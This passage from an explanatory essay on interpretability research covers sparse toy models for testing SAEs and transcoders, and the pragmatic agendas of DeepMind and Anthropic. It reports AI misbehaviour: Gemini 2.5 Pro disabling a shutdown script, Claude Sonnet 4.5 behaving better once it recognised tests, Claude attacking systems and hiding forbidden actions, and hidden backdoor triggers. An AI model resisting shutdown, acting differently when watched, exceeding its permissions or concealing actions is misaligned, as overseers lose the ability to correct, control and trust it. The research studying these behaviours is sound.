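Researchers can't easily check an SAE's latents because nobody knows a real model's features. For *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose units they could compare with the latents. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output at each token. This makes the activations sparse, though the weights are dense.

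A language model described 100 of the neurons and then used its descriptions to tell passages that activated them from passages that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 60.5% on neurons from a dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% on those from a dense model with the same number of neurons. Having more neurons helped much less than limiting how many could be active. The circuits for single predictions were also small, with a median of 12 neurons.

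The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP. They gave each the right number of total and active latents, so both could in principle have recovered the neurons' output vectors exactly. The average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned one was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score roughly 0.24. The transcoder still scored higher than the SAE when the researchers changed the sparsity rule. This supports using transcoders to find the parts of a computation, but even under these favourable conditions the transcoder recovered the vectors only approximately.

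Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study polysemanticity. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time. So compressing a computation learned from ordinary language can produce the kind of polysemantic neuron that the superposition hypothesis predicts. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces them this way, because the researchers chose the computation that the dense network had to compress.

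The model is also much simpler than a production model. Its neurons mostly represent grammar, characters' states and story conventions, so a method that works on it could still fail on abstract reasoning. But if a method can't recover known neurons in this model, we have little reason to trust it on a larger one.

### Understanding what the job needs

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. In hindsight, they learned little from this because nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from practical tests, such as the test in which linear probes outperformed SAEs. They also noted that most existing methods work poorly on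 large models that reason at length and act as agents.

They now recommend starting with a proxy task, a test on current models that measures progress towards a real safety goal. Researchers should try prompting, probes and simple steering first, and develop new methods only if those fail.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how Sonnet recognised a test to do this. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

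The DeepMind team's own example didn't require looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

That method depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, which they are doing less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gives this as one reason Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models. Another is that Claude has attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find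 out why. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models' activations for problems that don't appear in their text. It also continues to do basic science by studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

### Which questions need a full account

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that the pragmatic approach steers people away from important discoveries by demanding a path to impact, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replies that most progress comes from incremental work. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete on task scores with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything.

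Google DeepMind partly agrees, and warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark while catching only models that write "I should lie now". It also accepts that ambitious reverse engineering might eventually work and says this work should continue as one bet among several. The team would count a successful prediction about new inputs as progress, so Gao and colleagues' bracket result meets its standard. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long to wait for such results and whether they will come from production models.

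The pragmatic approach works best for questions about a particular behaviour in a current model, such as whether Gemini resisted shutdown out of confusion. It is less reliable when the answer depends on why an edit worked. Several directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from saying it was being tested but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone, so the researchers had to check whether the direction they used had side effects. The rise to 8% is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but not a precise estimate of how Sonnet would behave outside tests.

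Researchers can use specially trained models to determine whether a method recovers known units, or whether a simple mechanism is enough for a task. Finding out whether Claude uses that mechanism requires testing Claude itself.

A complete decomposition would be most useful for showing that something is absent, for example that no rare phrase makes a model write insecure code. Tests can find such a trigger, but neither tests nor an explanation of only part of the model can rule one out. VPD is meant for this kind of question but can't answer it yet. A mechanism that matters on one input in a million would hardly change the average loss, so the decomposition could miss it and still score well.
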